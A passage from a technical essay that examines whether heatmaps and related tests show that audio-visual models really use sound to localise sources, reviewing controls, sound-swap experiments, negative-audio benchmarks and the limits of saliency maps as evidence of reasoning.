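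In April, *Generate, Analyze, and Refine* (Park and Kim, 2026) reported 60.2% without task-specific training. Park and Kim prompted Qwen2.5-Omni, a language model that accepts pictures and sound, to draw a box and name the sound, then check whether the two fit together and adjust the box if necessary. With a simple prompt, the same model scored 39.4%.

The model received the same kind of recording in both cases, so the gain of about 21 points does not show how much it relied on the sound. It may have drawn better boxes around objects it had already identified by sight. Neither paper's VGG-SS comparison includes a vision-only model. MiniGPT-v2 is also an old control, and a current vision model might score well above 48.88%. Running Qwen2.5-Omni through the same three steps with the sound muted would be a better control, because it would change only the recording.

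### What to print beside the score

A good overlap score supports claim 3 for the test set as a whole, provided that the examples resemble the cases of interest. It does not support the other four claims, because the central box also overlaps the source in most Flickr-SoundNet pictures, although it involves no features that favour a class and no prediction that could depend on a region.

Claim 4, that the sound caused the model to highlight the region, needs at least a comparison with methods that receive no audio. The most useful controls are a central box that covers half the image, an image-only heatmap and a vision-only model prompted to find the likely sound source. The table compares RCGrad's results with published scores for these controls.

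| Map or model | Flickr-SoundNet | VGG-SS |
|---|---|---|
| RCGrad, with sound | 67.9% | 22.6% |
| Central box | 61.8% | 32.3% |
| Image-only Grad-CAM, top 100 classes | 52.7% | – |
| Image-only object map | 77.2% | 36.6% |
| Vision-only model | 66.8% | 48.9% |

*Localizing Visual Sounds the Easy Way* introduced the object map, which comes from the activations of an ImageNet-trained network, as an addition to an audio-visual model. Many later papers combine it with their own heatmaps to improve their scores. Senocak, Ryu and colleagues found that it raised the score of LVS on VGG-SS from 30.3% to 40.9%. A paper that uses an object map should therefore also report its score without the map and the score of the map alone.

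These figures come from several papers, so small differences between them mean little. LVS scored 34.4% on VGG-SS in its original paper, 30.3% when Senocak, Ryu and colleagues tested the released model, and 26.3% in tests by Wu and colleagues, who could obtain only 4,436 of the videos. A new paper should run every control on the same pictures with the same code and threshold. It should also report small and large objects separately, since the central box loses most of its advantage on small ones.

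A model may beat all of these controls because it uses the sound or because it has a better image network. Scoring the same model with and without the recording, as Oya and colleagues did, distinguishes between these explanations.

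## Changing the sound to see whether the map follows

A direct test of claim 4, that the model highlighted a region because of the sound, is to keep the image, change the sound and see whether the highlighted region moves. Researchers have run versions of this test on more than a dozen models, and several produced nearly the same map whatever recording they received.

### Running the test

For a photograph that shows a dog and a piano, the procedure is:

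1. Fix the score, the layer and, for a classifier, the class.
2. Make a map with the original recording, here a bark.
3. Make maps of the same photograph with piano music, with a siren that is not in the picture, with noise and with silence.
4. Save the raw values of every map before rescaling.
5. Compare the position of the hottest point, the highest raw value, and the overlap between the regions above a common cut-off.
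6. Repeat with many photographs, and add a second bark for each as a control.

The second bark shows how much the map changes between two recordings of the same kind of sound. If the map shifts as much with the second bark as with the piano music, the shift with the piano music is not evidence that the map follows the source.

The table shows possible results for three models. The numbers are invented, and each entry gives the hottest object and its raw heat.

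| Sound | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bark | Dog, 0.80 | Dog, 0.80 | Dog, 0.80 |
| Piano music | Piano, 0.70 | Dog, 0.80 | Dog, 0.10 |
| Siren, off screen | Dog, 0.10 | Dog, 0.80 | Dog, 0.10 |
| Noise | Piano, 0.08 | Dog, 0.80 | Dog, 0.08 |
| Silence | Dog, 0.05 | Dog, 0.80 | Dog, 0.05 |

Model A uses the sound to choose a region. With a cut-off of 0.4, it marks the dog for the bark, the piano for the piano music and nothing for the other sounds, so its bark map does not overlap with the others. Model B ignores the sound, and its maps overlap completely.

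In Model C, the sound controls how strong the heat is but not where it falls. Only the piano music distinguishes it from Model A, because both models' maps are blank for silence, noise and the siren. If a researcher rescaled each map separately, Model C would look just like Model B. Testing claim 4 therefore requires a second visible object and the raw map values.

The same test would help interpret the two dog maps that He and colleagues published. Their categories include motorcycles, so one could keep the photograph of the dog, play engine noise instead and draw the map for "dog bark" again. If the heat stayed on the mouth, better image features learned in training would be the likelier explanation.

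### Choosing the replacement sounds

An off-screen sound has to be clearly unrelated to the picture. Six VGG-SS categories involve dogs, so a sound from a different category could still come from a dog. *A Critical Assessment of Visual Sound Source Localization Models Including Negative Audio* sorts the categories into eight broad groups, such as animals, vehicles and musical instruments, and takes each off-screen sound from a different group than the picture's. It uses a string of random values for noise and an empty track for silence. The researchers repeated the random choices ten times and averaged the results.

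Recent work on language models that accept video uses similar swaps but tests the models' answers, not heatmaps. *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?* (2026) automatically pairs each video with a dissimilar recording by comparing written descriptions of the two, then keeps the 250 most mismatched pairs. *When Vision Speaks for Sound* (2026) instead uses replacement soundtracks that are plausible on their own but do not fit the visible event.

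*When Vision Speaks for Sound* also shifts the original soundtrack earlier or later. This would be a useful test for video heatmaps because the recording stays familiar and only its timing changes. After the shift, the map should change noticeably if the model relies on timing, but not if it only matches barks with dogs.

### Joining two pictures

Oya and colleagues built a test in which the model has to choose between two sources. Their concat-and-localise protocol takes two pictures and their recordings from the Flickr-SoundNet test set, joins the pictures side by side and shrinks the result to the original size. The model receives the joined picture with one of the recordings, and the correct answer is the annotated source in the picture that matches it. Pairing the same joined picture with the other recording gives a second example.

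They made 1,000 examples and scored their two-part model before and after it used the sound to choose among the possible sources. The table gives the share of examples with an overlap above 0.5 for each amount of training data.

| Training pairs | Image only | With sound | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 23.4% | 24.8% | 1.4 |
| 2,500 | 23.5% | 27.3% | 3.8 |
| 10,000 | 28.2% | 35.4% | 7.2 |
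| 144,000 | 30.2% | 41.6% | 11.4 |

Random prediction scored 20.0%. On the ordinary test set, sound added only 1.6 points to the same fully trained model's score, so joining the pictures made its contribution much easier to see. The gap also grew with training, which suggests that the model needed many examples to learn which sounds go with which objects.

An image-only map could score higher than 41.6%, so the evidence that the model used the sound is the gap between the scores of two maps from the same model. Suppose an image-only map outlines both objects perfectly, and they cover 20% and 10% of the joined picture. Its overlap with the larger object is 20/30, or 0.67, which passes, and its overlap with the smaller one is 10/30, or 0.33, which fails. Such a map would pass for one of the two recordings in almost every pair and score about 50%.

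In *Aligning Sight and Sound*, Senocak and colleagues propose a stricter measure, interactive IoU, which counts a picture as a success only if the map is right for every sounding object in it. With a threshold of 0.5, one fixed region cannot be right for two separate objects, because more than half of the region would have to lie on each.

This guarantee fails if the cut-off adapts to the size of each object. Suppose a fixed heatmap is hottest on an object that covers 10% of the picture and next hottest on one that covers 40%. The top 10% of pixels match the small object exactly, an overlap of 1. The top 40% cover the small object and three quarters of the large one, so their overlap with the large object is 30/50, or 0.6. The same heatmap therefore passes for both objects.

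Senocak and colleagues also made IS3, a test set for swapping sounds without joining photographs together. They used an image generator to make pictures that each show two objects from VGG-SS categories, and each picture comes with a recording for each object.

### Silence, noise and off-screen sound

*A Critical Assessment* reports tests of seven models on extended versions of VGG-SS and IS3, in which each picture is also paired with silence, noise and an off-screen sound. Only RCGrad used Grad-CAM. The other six coloured each position by the cosine similarity between its features and those of the sound.

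The researchers set one cut-off per model. For each of the three types of negative audio, they took the highest similarity in each map and found the 75th percentile of these maxima. They used the highest of the three percentiles as the cut-off. They then measured the share of the picture above it, which should be zero for negative audio. The table gives their results on VGG-SS, in percent. The "adapted" column uses the known size of the object to set the cut-off.

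| Model | Success, adapted | Success, common cut-off | Area, silence | Area, noise | Area, off-screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RCGrad | 37.1 | 11.7 | 4.42 | 4.43 | 4.41 |
| LVS | 38.6 | 2.3 | 1.51 | 0.07 | 0.54 |
| EZ-VSL | 44.7 | 12.8 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 1.86 |
| FNAC | 48.0 | 12.7 | 3.81 | 3.81 | 2.70 |
| SLAVC | 49.6 | 18.3 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 4.73 |
| SSL-TIE | 49.9 | 18.7 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 1.98 |
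| SSL-Align | 53.1 | 16.7 | 1.05 | 0.29 | 1.79 |

For the six similarity models, the small areas offer limited reassurance because they result largely from the choice of cut-off, which leaves at least three quarters of the negative maps blank. The same cut-off also lowers the success rate with the true sound, from 53.1% to 16.7% for SSL-Align and from 38.6% to 2.3% for LVS.

The cut-offs lowered performance so much because most models' highest similarities covered similar ranges with true and negative audio. Suppose a small dog has a similarity of 0.40 with a bark, and a large dog in another picture has a similarity of 0.45 with silence. Any cut-off low enough to mark the small dog when it barks will also mark the large dog when there is no sound.

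The paper's F_LOC measure is the harmonic mean of the success rate and the share of the picture left blank with negative audio. For these models, the blank share is always above 95%, so F_LOC ranks them in the same order as the success rate with the common cut-off. F_LOC therefore adds little information about which models respond to sound.

The overlap between a model's maps for different sounds shows more directly whether the map follows the sound. By this measure, SSL-TIE did best on VGG-SS and SSL-Align on IS3. The paper concludes that many models fail to adjust their maps properly, but it sets no threshold for counting them exactly.

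One published example shows how the failures differ. The picture contains a man and a ukulele, and each model received the man's voice, the ukulele's sound and the three negative sounds. Only SSL-TIE marked part of the right object for both sounds and nothing for the negative sounds. EZ-VSL, SLAVC and FNAC marked nothing for the negative sounds, but also nothing for the man's voice. LVS highlighted almost the same region for the man, the ukulele and silence. SSL-Align, the best model on that test set overall, failed for the man and for silence. RCGrad gave the same map for all five sounds.

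### Why a Grad-CAM map might stay still

RCGrad's fixed map is surprising, because its channel weights come from the embedding of the sound. The embeddings may be too similar to one another. Suppose the activation is 4 in the dog feature map and 2 in the piano feature map. If the embedding is (1.0, 0.9) for a bark and (0.9, 1.0) for piano music, then, leaving out the constant factor, the dog's heat is 4.0 with the bark and 3.6 with the music, while the piano's is 1.8 and 2.0. The dog is hottest with either sound, even though both weights change.

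Wu and colleagues rescale every RCGrad map to run from 0 to 1, and *A Critical Assessment* keeps the values above 0.75. In this example, only the dog would pass in either case. Because of the rescaling, an RCGrad map always has a region above the cut-off, even for silence, so its 4.4% area is not comparable with the other models' areas. The nearly constant area is consistent with a fixed map, but also with a spot of fixed size that moves around.

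RCGrad had a success rate of only 1.1% on IS3, even when the cut-off used the object's size, compared with 39% to 63% for the other six models. Ignoring the sound cannot easily explain this, since a map that always marked the more prominent object would succeed far more often. The generated pictures may have been too unlike the photographs RCGrad was trained on, or something may have gone wrong in the set-up. The result is therefore weak evidence about Grad-CAM maps in general.

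### Training on silence and noise

Juanola and colleagues tried to fix these failures in a model called SSL-SaN, which builds on SSL-TIE. During training, they paired every picture with silence and with noise as well as its own sound. They also added a penalty for each, the sum of the squared similarities over the map:

L = Σᵢⱼ S(a, vᵢⱼ)²

Here a is the embedding of the silence or noise, vᵢⱼ is the image feature vector at position (i, j), and S is their cosine similarity. The penalty is zero only if the similarity is zero at every position.

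Juanola and colleagues tested the model on VGG-SS and on IS3+, their corrected version of IS3. Many of the recordings in IS3 came from videos with background music, mixed sounds or a louder source off screen. They replaced these with clean recordings, mostly from a sound effects library, and merged categories that looked the same in the pictures, such as "cat growling" and "cat caterwauling".

| Test set and model | Success, common cut-off | Area, silence | Area, noise | Area, off-screen |
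|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-SS, SSL-TIE | 27.8% | 0.78% | 0.68% | 2.50% |
| VGG-SS, SSL-SaN | 29.6% | 0.01% | 0.00% | 1.72% |
| IS3+, SSL-TIE | 16.4% | 0.49% | 0.40% | 3.03% |
| IS3+, SSL-SaN | 19.1% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 2.09% |

SSL-SaN's maps were almost always blank for silence and noise, but the highlighted area shrank by only about a third for off-screen sounds. A network can learn to produce blank maps for silence and noise just by recognising these unusual inputs. It has to compare the sound with the picture to produce a blank map for an off-screen siren.

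Not all of the improvement came from the new training. On the AVSBench videos, the success rate was 28.4% for the published SSL-TIE and 32.8% for SSL-SaN. Juanola and colleagues also trained a version without silence, noise or the penalties, which reached 31.6%. Compared with that version, the new training added 1.2 points and lowered the off-screen area only from 1.00% to 0.95%. It nearly eliminated the responses to silence and noise, which had each covered about 2.5% of the picture. Adding silence and noise without the penalties reduced these areas only to 1.75% for silence and 1.01% for noise.

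The clean recordings made little difference to most scores. SSL-SaN scored 18.9% on the old IS3 and 19.1% on IS3+, so faulty audio was probably not the main reason for the low results. ACL, which uses an image segmentation network trained on human annotations, had the highest score on IS3+, at 44.8%.

Juanola and colleagues also introduced separability, a measure of how well a single cut-off could work. It is the level that three quarters of the true-sound maxima exceed, minus the level that three quarters of the negative maxima stay below. SSL-SaN scored 0.10 on VGG-SS but −0.03 on IS3+, where only ACL scored above zero. Even with a positive score, a cut-off between the two levels would leave up to a quarter of the true sounds with no heat and give some heat to up to a quarter of the negative ones.

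### Segmentation models that ignore the soundtrack

The clearest results come from models that output an outline of the sounding object instead of a heatmap. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Do Audio-Visual Segmentation Models Truly Segment Sounding Objects?*, ran the same four sounds through models trained on AVSBench. The table gives the mean percentage overlap between the model's outline and the object that made the original sound. In the last three columns, lower is better.

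| Model | True sound | Silence | Noise | Off-screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAVP | 78.7 | 78.7 | 78.7 | 78.7 |
| COMBO | 84.7 | 84.6 | 84.6 | 84.6 |
| SAMA-AVS | 83.1 | 56.2 | 59.3 | 68.7 |
| AVSBench model | 78.7 | 76.6 | 77.6 | 78.2 |
| AVSBench model, retrained | 78.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

CAVP's scores on videos with several possible sources were also identical, at 45.8, across the four sounds. These models had learned to outline the likely object from the image, and the usual score did not reveal this.

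For the retrained version in the last row, Li and colleagues made 10% of the training pairs negative and added a loss that teaches the network to recognise whether picture and sound match. The negative pairs alone did not help. The added loss compares the sound with the image features averaged over all positions, so the network may have learned a single yes-or-no check for the whole picture, like Model C. Li and colleagues did not test the retrained network on one picture with two sound sources, playing each source's sound in turn, which would have shown whether it could also pick out the source that matched the sound.

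### Several objects of the same kind in video

Playing the sound of a different kind of object does not test whether a model can tell which of two dogs is barking. When the model from *Whence the Voice?* received birdsong, it marked all the birds in the picture. That map is correct if they are all singing, but it would probably be the same if only one were.

In *What's Making That Sound Right Now?*, Choi, Lee and Kwak (2025) addressed this problem with AVATAR, the set of 5,000 videos on which Malard and colleagues later tested PE-AV. They marked the objects that were making a sound in 24,266 frames, and people checked the tenth of a second around each frame. The frames fall into four groups: one clear sound, several sounds at once, one object making a sound among others of its kind, and a source off screen. Another subset has videos in which the source changes over time.

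They compared TAVLO, their own video model, with three models that take single images. TAVLO links the sound and picture at each moment, then links the moments with one another. The table gives cIoU scores in percent.

| Model | One sound | Mixed sounds | Others of the same kind | Changing source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLAVC | 9.1 | 6.3 | 6.4 | 4.8 |
| EZ-VSL | 12.2 | 7.7 | 7.0 | 5.3 |
| SSL-TIE | 13.1 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 5.0 |
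| TAVLO | 13.4 | 14.1 | 12.1 | 13.0 |

The image models lost much of their accuracy when there were other objects of the same kind, and TAVLO lost little. In one drumming video, TAVLO stayed on the snare drum that was sounding, while the image models often highlighted silent drums. But TAVLO's input also included movement, and a moving drumstick may identify the right drum without any sound. Choi and colleagues note that the comparison is not entirely fair for this reason. Running TAVLO on the same videos with a swapped or delayed soundtrack would show how much the audio contributed.

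The usual rescaling guarantees a marked region even when nothing in view is making a sound. Choi and colleagues instead chose a cut-off for each model that 10% of the pixels exceeded across all labelled frames. A model whose heat did not change at all for off-screen sounds would therefore leave about 90% of the pixels unmarked in off-screen frames. TAVLO left 91.2% unmarked and SSL-TIE left 90.8%, both close to that baseline. EZ-VSL left 95.4% unmarked, which indicates a real drop in heat.

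### People and models with conflicting cues

In *Seeing Sound, Hearing Sight*, Jia, Xie and colleagues (2025) moved the apparent position of the sound instead of changing the kind of sound. They used a 3D simulator to place recordings at chosen points in photographs and produce the stereo sound a listener in front of the screen would hear. In 4,050 trials, fifteen people wearing headphones clicked where they thought the sound came from. Each model's answer was the hottest point of a map that compared sound and image features.

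In the matching condition, a bark came from the dog. In the conflicting condition, the bark came from another object, such as a cat, while the dog was elsewhere in the picture. In a further condition, the photograph contained no dog at all. The table gives the share of correct answers for objects that covered 5% to 15% of the picture. (Jia and colleagues call SSL-Align "IS3", the name of the test set that its developers made.)

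| | Sound from the matching object | Sound from another object | No matching object |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 56.6% | 39.5% | 35.3% |
| SSL-Align | 13.5% | 7.9% | 11.0% |
| Random point | 9.5% | 9.5% | 9.5% |

SSL-Align received a single channel, the average of left and right, which contains almost no information about direction. If the sound was a bark and the map highlighted the silent dog, the test counted that as wrong, even though the map had followed the kind of sound. The low scores in the last two columns therefore do not show that the sound had no effect on the map. The comparison shows that people, unlike this model, can use direction when it contradicts what they see.

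Jia and colleagues also gave the models silence or noise and checked whether the hottest point fell on something that could make a sound, such as a person or an animal. For medium-sized objects, SSL-Align's hottest point did so in 32.0% of cases with silence and 58.0% with noise, compared with 9.5% for a random point. The model therefore often placed the hottest point on likely sources using the image alone. The test always takes the hottest point, however faint the map, so a very faint map counts as much as a strong one.

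They then trained SSL-Align further on their stereo recordings. In photographs with two to five objects of the same kind, the stereo model's hottest point fell on an object of the right kind 89.5% of the time, but on the one making the sound only 14.3% of the time. For people, the figures were 99.1% and 63.9%. Choosing at random among the objects of the right kind would have given the model at least 17.9%, a fifth of 89.5%, because there were at most five of them. Its hottest point may have tended to fall on larger objects than the one making the sound. The second channel gave the model information about direction, but the model still made little use of that information here.

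### Which results apply to Grad-CAM maps

Only one model in these experiments, RCGrad, produced Grad-CAM maps. The others used similarity maps, related feature comparisons or segmentation outlines. The closest other evidence is the earlier wrong-soundtrack test of Layer-Truncated Attribution.

The similarity results apply most directly to models that take the dot product of the sound features and the averaged image features, because the Grad-CAM map and the similarity map are then nearly the same. In an additive classifier, changing the sound cannot change the map of a class score, so the test only confirms that the code works. In models where the sound reweights the image features or is combined with them, the outcome depends on what the network learned, so each model has to be tested separately.

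Similarities always lie between −1 and 1, but raw Grad-CAM values have no fixed range, so the cut-offs and marked areas do not apply to Grad-CAM maps. To compare a photograph's Grad-CAM maps across sounds, one can divide them all by the maximum of the map for the true sound, which preserves their relative strength.

### Movement and stillness that mislead

A map can move because the class changed. Owens and colleagues made maps for speech and for flowing water that marked different objects, although their network has no audio input. In a classifier that takes both audio and visual input, a new recording can change the top label. Software that maps the top label by default will then draw a different map unless the researcher fixes the class.

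Swapped pairs also differ from the network's training pairs. A dog with a siren is rare in ordinary video, and pure noise is rarer still, so the map may change because the input is unusual. Results with the sound of another visible object are easier to interpret, since that object and its sound belong together. Matching the loudness of the recordings and using several of each kind also helps. Even then, a change in the map shows only that the sound influenced it. Claim 4 requires that, in most of the pictures, the heat moves to the object whose sound is playing.

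If the map stays the same when the sound changes, the prediction may still depend on the sound, because in an additive classifier the sound affects the score but not the map. Reporting the score beside each map distinguishes such a classifier from a network whose output does not depend on the sound.

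## What the map can say about the model's reasoning

A sound-swap test can show that changing the recording moves the heat from one object to another. Claim 5, that the model reasoned from the sound to its source, needs more evidence because it also depends on what the model recognised in the hot region and how it combined that with everything else. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes part of this gap as the difference between "where" and "what", because heatmaps show where a model looks but people have to guess what it sees there.

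### One guitarist, several mechanisms

Suppose a video shows a guitarist on a stage, a classifier labels it "playing guitar", and the Grad-CAM heatmap highlights the guitar and the strumming hand. Several mechanisms could produce that heatmap, and a different change to the clip would lower the label's score under each one.

| What the network may rely on | Change that should lower the score |
|---|---|
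| The shape of the guitar | Give the player a banjo |
| The pose of the hand | Put the guitar on a stand with nobody playing |
| The stage | Move the same player to a kitchen |
| Movement in time with the sound | Delay the soundtrack |

The stage can be responsible for the classifier's prediction even if the heatmap highlights the guitar, because a cell in the middle of the grid also responds to the lights and curtains around the instrument.

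Even if we knew that the network had detected both a guitar and a hand, we would not know how it had combined them. Suppose each object fills one cell of its own feature map, with an activation of 2. One network adds the two activations to get its score, and another multiplies them.

| | Adding | Multiplying |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 2 + 2 = 4 | 2 × 2 = 4 |
| Channel weight of each feature map, up to a constant | 1 | 2 |
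| Raw heat on the guitar and on the hand | 2 each | 4 each |
| Heat after rescaling | 1 each | 1 each |
| Score with the hand hidden | 2 | 0 |

The multiplying network gives a high score only when a guitar and a hand appear together, while the adding network gives a partial score for either one alone. When both are visible, the two networks produce identical scores and finished heatmaps, so the difference appears only when one of the objects is hidden.

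In *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2021) studied this problem using networks whose rules they knew. They drew small pictures containing a letter and two boxes, then trained networks to follow a chosen rule, such as answering yes only when both boxes are present. They checked that the networks followed each rule by adding and removing shapes. Grad-CAM did reasonably well when the rule used a single shape, but much worse when it combined several. With integrated gradients, one of the best methods in the comparison, nearly every shape lit up under every rule, so a viewer could not have inferred the rule from the maps.

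One box was 4 pixels wide in a 64-pixel picture, so Grad-CAM's coarse grid may explain part of its poor result. But the other methods, including those with much finer maps, also got worse on the combined rules. This matters for claim 5 because reasoning from sound to source is a rule that combines several pieces of evidence.

### The doctor–nurse experiment

The best example of learning about a model's reasoning from Grad-CAM is in the original paper. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a VGG-16 network to distinguish doctors from nurses, using the top 250 pictures of each from an image search engine. The network did well on other pictures from the same search but classified only 82% of the test set correctly. Its heatmaps fell on faces and hair, and it labelled several female doctors as nurses and male nurses as doctors. The training pictures had the same bias, since 78% of the doctors were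 men and 93% of the nurses were women.

The researchers added female doctors and male nurses to the training set, kept the number of pictures per class the same, and retrained the network. It then got 90% right on a more balanced test set. In the published examples, the retrained network's heatmaps highlighted the white coat, the stethoscope and the short sleeves of a nurse's uniform.

The heatmap was useful here because it drew the researchers' attention to the face. But a face also shows age, expression and glasses, and heat on a face does not distinguish these from gender. The pattern of errors and the make-up of the training set suggested that the model was using gender, and the researchers tested this by retraining it on data with a different balance of men and women. The retraining is therefore much stronger evidence for the conclusion than the heatmap is.

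Even the intervention leaves some doubt, because the new pictures may have helped simply by adding variety. A control with as many new pictures but the old gender balance would have tested this. Separate accuracy figures for men and women, before and after the change, would also have been more direct evidence than the overall figure.

The first network probably used more than gender. A rule that labels every man a doctor and every woman a nurse would be right for 85.5% of the original training pictures, but for only 50% of a test set with equal numbers of men and women in each job. The network scored 82%, so if its test set was close to that balance, it must have relied heavily on other features too. A reader who saw only that the heatmaps highlighted faces and hair could easily have missed this.

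It also helped that gender bias is a familiar problem, so the researchers could recognise it. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when people do not know which shortcut to look for. They planted shortcuts in the training data, such as a hospital tag on the hand X-rays of children before puberty, and confirmed that the networks relied on them. The heatmaps marked the tag when it was in the picture, but they also tended to mark it for networks that did not use it.

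In the same work, 200 people rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 to 5. A classifier that relied on a shortcut got a median rating of 4 when people saw no explanation. When they saw heatmaps from SmoothGrad, a gradient-based method, the median was 3, whether or not the researchers had warned them about possible shortcuts. The heatmaps seem to have made people more cautious, but not enough to reject the faulty model. Adebayo and colleagues did not test Grad-CAM, so its maps might do better or worse. But no heatmap over the image can show a shortcut in the soundtrack, such as a microphone hum that happens to be in most of the guitar clips.

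### A cat with almost no probability

Selvaraju and colleagues present three other results as favourable to Grad-CAM, and each supports a narrower conclusion about reasoning than it may seem to.

VGG labelled an altered photograph of a dog and a cat "airliner", but the Grad-CAM maps for the dog and for "tiger cat" still marked the right animals. The probability of "tiger cat" had fallen from 0.1 to 6.5 × 10⁻¹⁷. The ratio of two class probabilities depends only on the difference between their scores, so the score for "airliner" must have been about 37 points higher than the score for "tiger cat".

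The map can help someone find the cat, but it does not explain why the network answered "airliner". The published figure has maps for the two animals but none for "airliner", the class the network chose. An explanation of the network's decision should change when the decision changes this drastically, but these maps hardly changed.

If a loud siren makes "ambulance" the top class in an audio-visual classifier, a Grad-CAM map for "dog barking" does not explain the model's answer.

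### A correlation with human attention

Selvaraju and colleagues also compared Grad-CAM with human attention, using a network that answers questions about photographs. The human maps came from *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering* (2016), in which people saw a blurred photograph and sharpened the parts they needed to answer a question. The rank correlation between the Grad-CAM maps and the human maps averaged 0.136 over 1,374 question-image pairs.

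Grad-CAM's maps matched human attention maps better than chance, although nobody had trained the network to match human attention. Selvaraju and colleagues call the network surprisingly good at locating the relevant regions. But a fixed map that was hottest in the centre, and ignored both the photograph and the question, matched the human maps far more closely than Grad-CAM did, with a correlation of 0.458. Maps from different people had a correlation of 0.623 with one another.

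The maps could be right about the network despite the low correlation, because the network may use different regions from those people use. A high correlation would not show that the network reasons like a person, because a network can learn to match human attention directly from examples of human maps. *Exploring Human-like Attention Supervision in Visual Question Answering* (2017) trained a network to do this, and the correlation between its maps and the human maps was 0.668, higher than the agreement between people.

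### Choosing the better model from its maps

In the trust study, 54 online workers compared VGG-16 with AlexNet, an older and less accurate network. They saw a visualisation from each network for the same photograph and rated which network seemed more reliable. Selvaraju and colleagues used only photographs that both networks had classified correctly, so the workers could not choose by counting mistakes. The average rating was 1.27 on a scale from −2 to 2, where positive numbers favoured VGG-16.

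The workers preferred the more accurate network, but they were shown Guided Grad-CAM maps, which add fine detail from Guided Backpropagation. Guided Backpropagation alone scored 1.00. Its pictures hardly change when the network's upper layers are randomised, so most of the preference may have come from sharper outlines rather than signs of better reasoning. The study did not include plain Grad-CAM maps, which most audio-visual papers print.

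With only two networks, the comparison also can't separate the effect of a network's accuracy from the effect of how its maps look. A stronger test would include a network that produces attractive maps but relies on a known shortcut. If people still preferred the more reliable network, the maps would be giving them some information about how that network works.

A related experiment in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) gives some reason to doubt that people can tell from a heatmap what a network relies on. Fifty people looked at heatmaps from networks trained on pictures with captions written on them, and judged whether the image or the caption mattered more to the network. They were right 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and they were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right. The heatmaps were made with integrated gradients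 and SmoothGrad, so the result applies only indirectly to Grad-CAM.

### What probes and interventions found in a language model

*Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?* (April 2026) shows how much more researchers can learn by combining several methods. The paper mainly studies Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, a small language model that accepts video and sound. The model described what it saw and heard in 250 ordinary clips and 250 clips with a mismatched soundtrack. A second language model scored how well each description matched the actual sounds. Scores averaged 60% for the ordinary clips and 23% for the mismatched ones.

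While the model was writing its description, it gave 40–50% of its attention to the audio in the first few layers and almost none after that. Attention to the video rose to 20–40% in the later layers. This seems to suggest that the model uses the audio only in the early layers.

Two further experiments complicate this picture. The researchers translated the model's internal values at each audio token into the nearest words in its vocabulary, a technique called the logit lens. In the last few layers, they found words such as "engine", "horse" and "keyboard" that fitted the recording. On the mismatched clips, these words covered 61.4% of the sound events, including some that the written descriptions left out. (The 61.4% and the 23% are not strictly comparable, because the score for descriptions also penalises invented sounds.)

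They then blocked attention to one input at a time, over nine layers at once, and asked the model only what it heard. On mismatched clips, blocking the audio in the late layers lowered the score by up to about half, even though the model's attention to the audio there was almost zero. Blocking the video in those layers raised the score nearly to the level for ordinary clips. The late layers therefore used the audio, and the video interfered with it. The attention weights did not show either fact, and a heatmap over the video frame would not have shown them either.

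In one example, a video showed a helicopter over a city, but the soundtrack contained a crying baby and a child speaking. The model's output described the clear sound of a helicopter, and its attention during that phrase was concentrated on the helicopter in the image. A figure showing this attention would look like excellent sound localisation, although the soundtrack contained no helicopter sound.

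The study also compared the model's words with the predictions of a related model that received only video. About 85% of the words describing sounds were among the video-only model's top three predictions. This suggests the model often inferred the sound from the picture, the reverse of claim 5.

Tests on other models gave broadly similar results, though blocking the video helped MiniCPM-o 2.6 less. Finding a word in a model's internal values does not prove that the model uses it, and blocking attention puts the network in a state that did not occur in training. But the conclusions rest on changes in the output, which are better evidence of what a model uses than a heatmap is.

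*When Vision Speaks for Sound* found the same weakness in larger models by changing only the clips. Gemini-3.1-Pro correctly reported sound in 100% of the original clips, but reported its absence in only 13.4% of the muted ones. When asked whether sound and picture were in step, Qwen3-Omni answered correctly for every original clip but for only about 1.4% of the shifted ones, because it nearly always answered yes. Further training on shifted clips made it better at judging timing but hardly helped with muted or swapped sound. Detecting when a sound occurs, whether it is present and whether it fits the picture therefore seem to be partly separate abilities, and success at one is weak evidence of the others.

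### Why a sensible-looking map is persuasive

People readily infer reasoning that a heatmap doesn't show. In one of Selvaraju and colleagues' examples, a network correctly answered "tennis ball" when asked what a person was hitting, but the heatmap did not highlight the ball. They concluded that the network had used context rather than the ball itself. They may be right, but a 14 by 14 heatmap can miss something as small as a tennis ball. Erasing the ball from the photograph would have tested their explanation.

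*Understanding Generalization, Robustness, and Interpretability in Low-Capacity Neural Networks* (2025) makes a similar unsupported inference. It compares heatmaps (not Grad-CAM) from a small digit classifier before and after removing 95% of its weights. Because both maps mark the same pen strokes, it concludes that the smaller network preserves the original's reasoning. But the adding and multiplying networks in the guitar example also have identical maps, even though they reason differently.

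Heatmaps also influence what people notice. In the user study in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), people who saw heatmaps more often mentioned features such as legs and tails, while those who did not see them more often mentioned colour and background. The researchers suspect that the maps may lead people to discount features that matter but are not highlighted. In *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025) identify confirmation bias as a typical flaw in this field, since people judge heatmaps against their own expectations.

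Readers of an audio-visual paper are also at a disadvantage because they can see the photograph but usually cannot hear the recording. *Believing without Seeing* (2025) notes that in the opposite situation, when people read a model's written explanation of an image they cannot see, they are especially likely to rely too much on the explanation. Someone who sees heat on a guitar may likewise assume that the guitar is audible and that the model detected its sound.

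Heatmaps are even weaker evidence when the examples are hand-picked. Suppose a method marks the right object in 30% of clips. From 100 clips, a researcher would have about 30 convincing maps to choose from for a four-map figure. If the four clips were drawn at random, all four maps would be right less than 1% of the time (0.3⁴ = 0.0081). Four good maps are therefore fairly strong evidence if the clips were drawn at random, but almost none if the researcher picked them. With transformers, the researcher can also choose among many versions of each map.

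### Language models as judges of heatmaps

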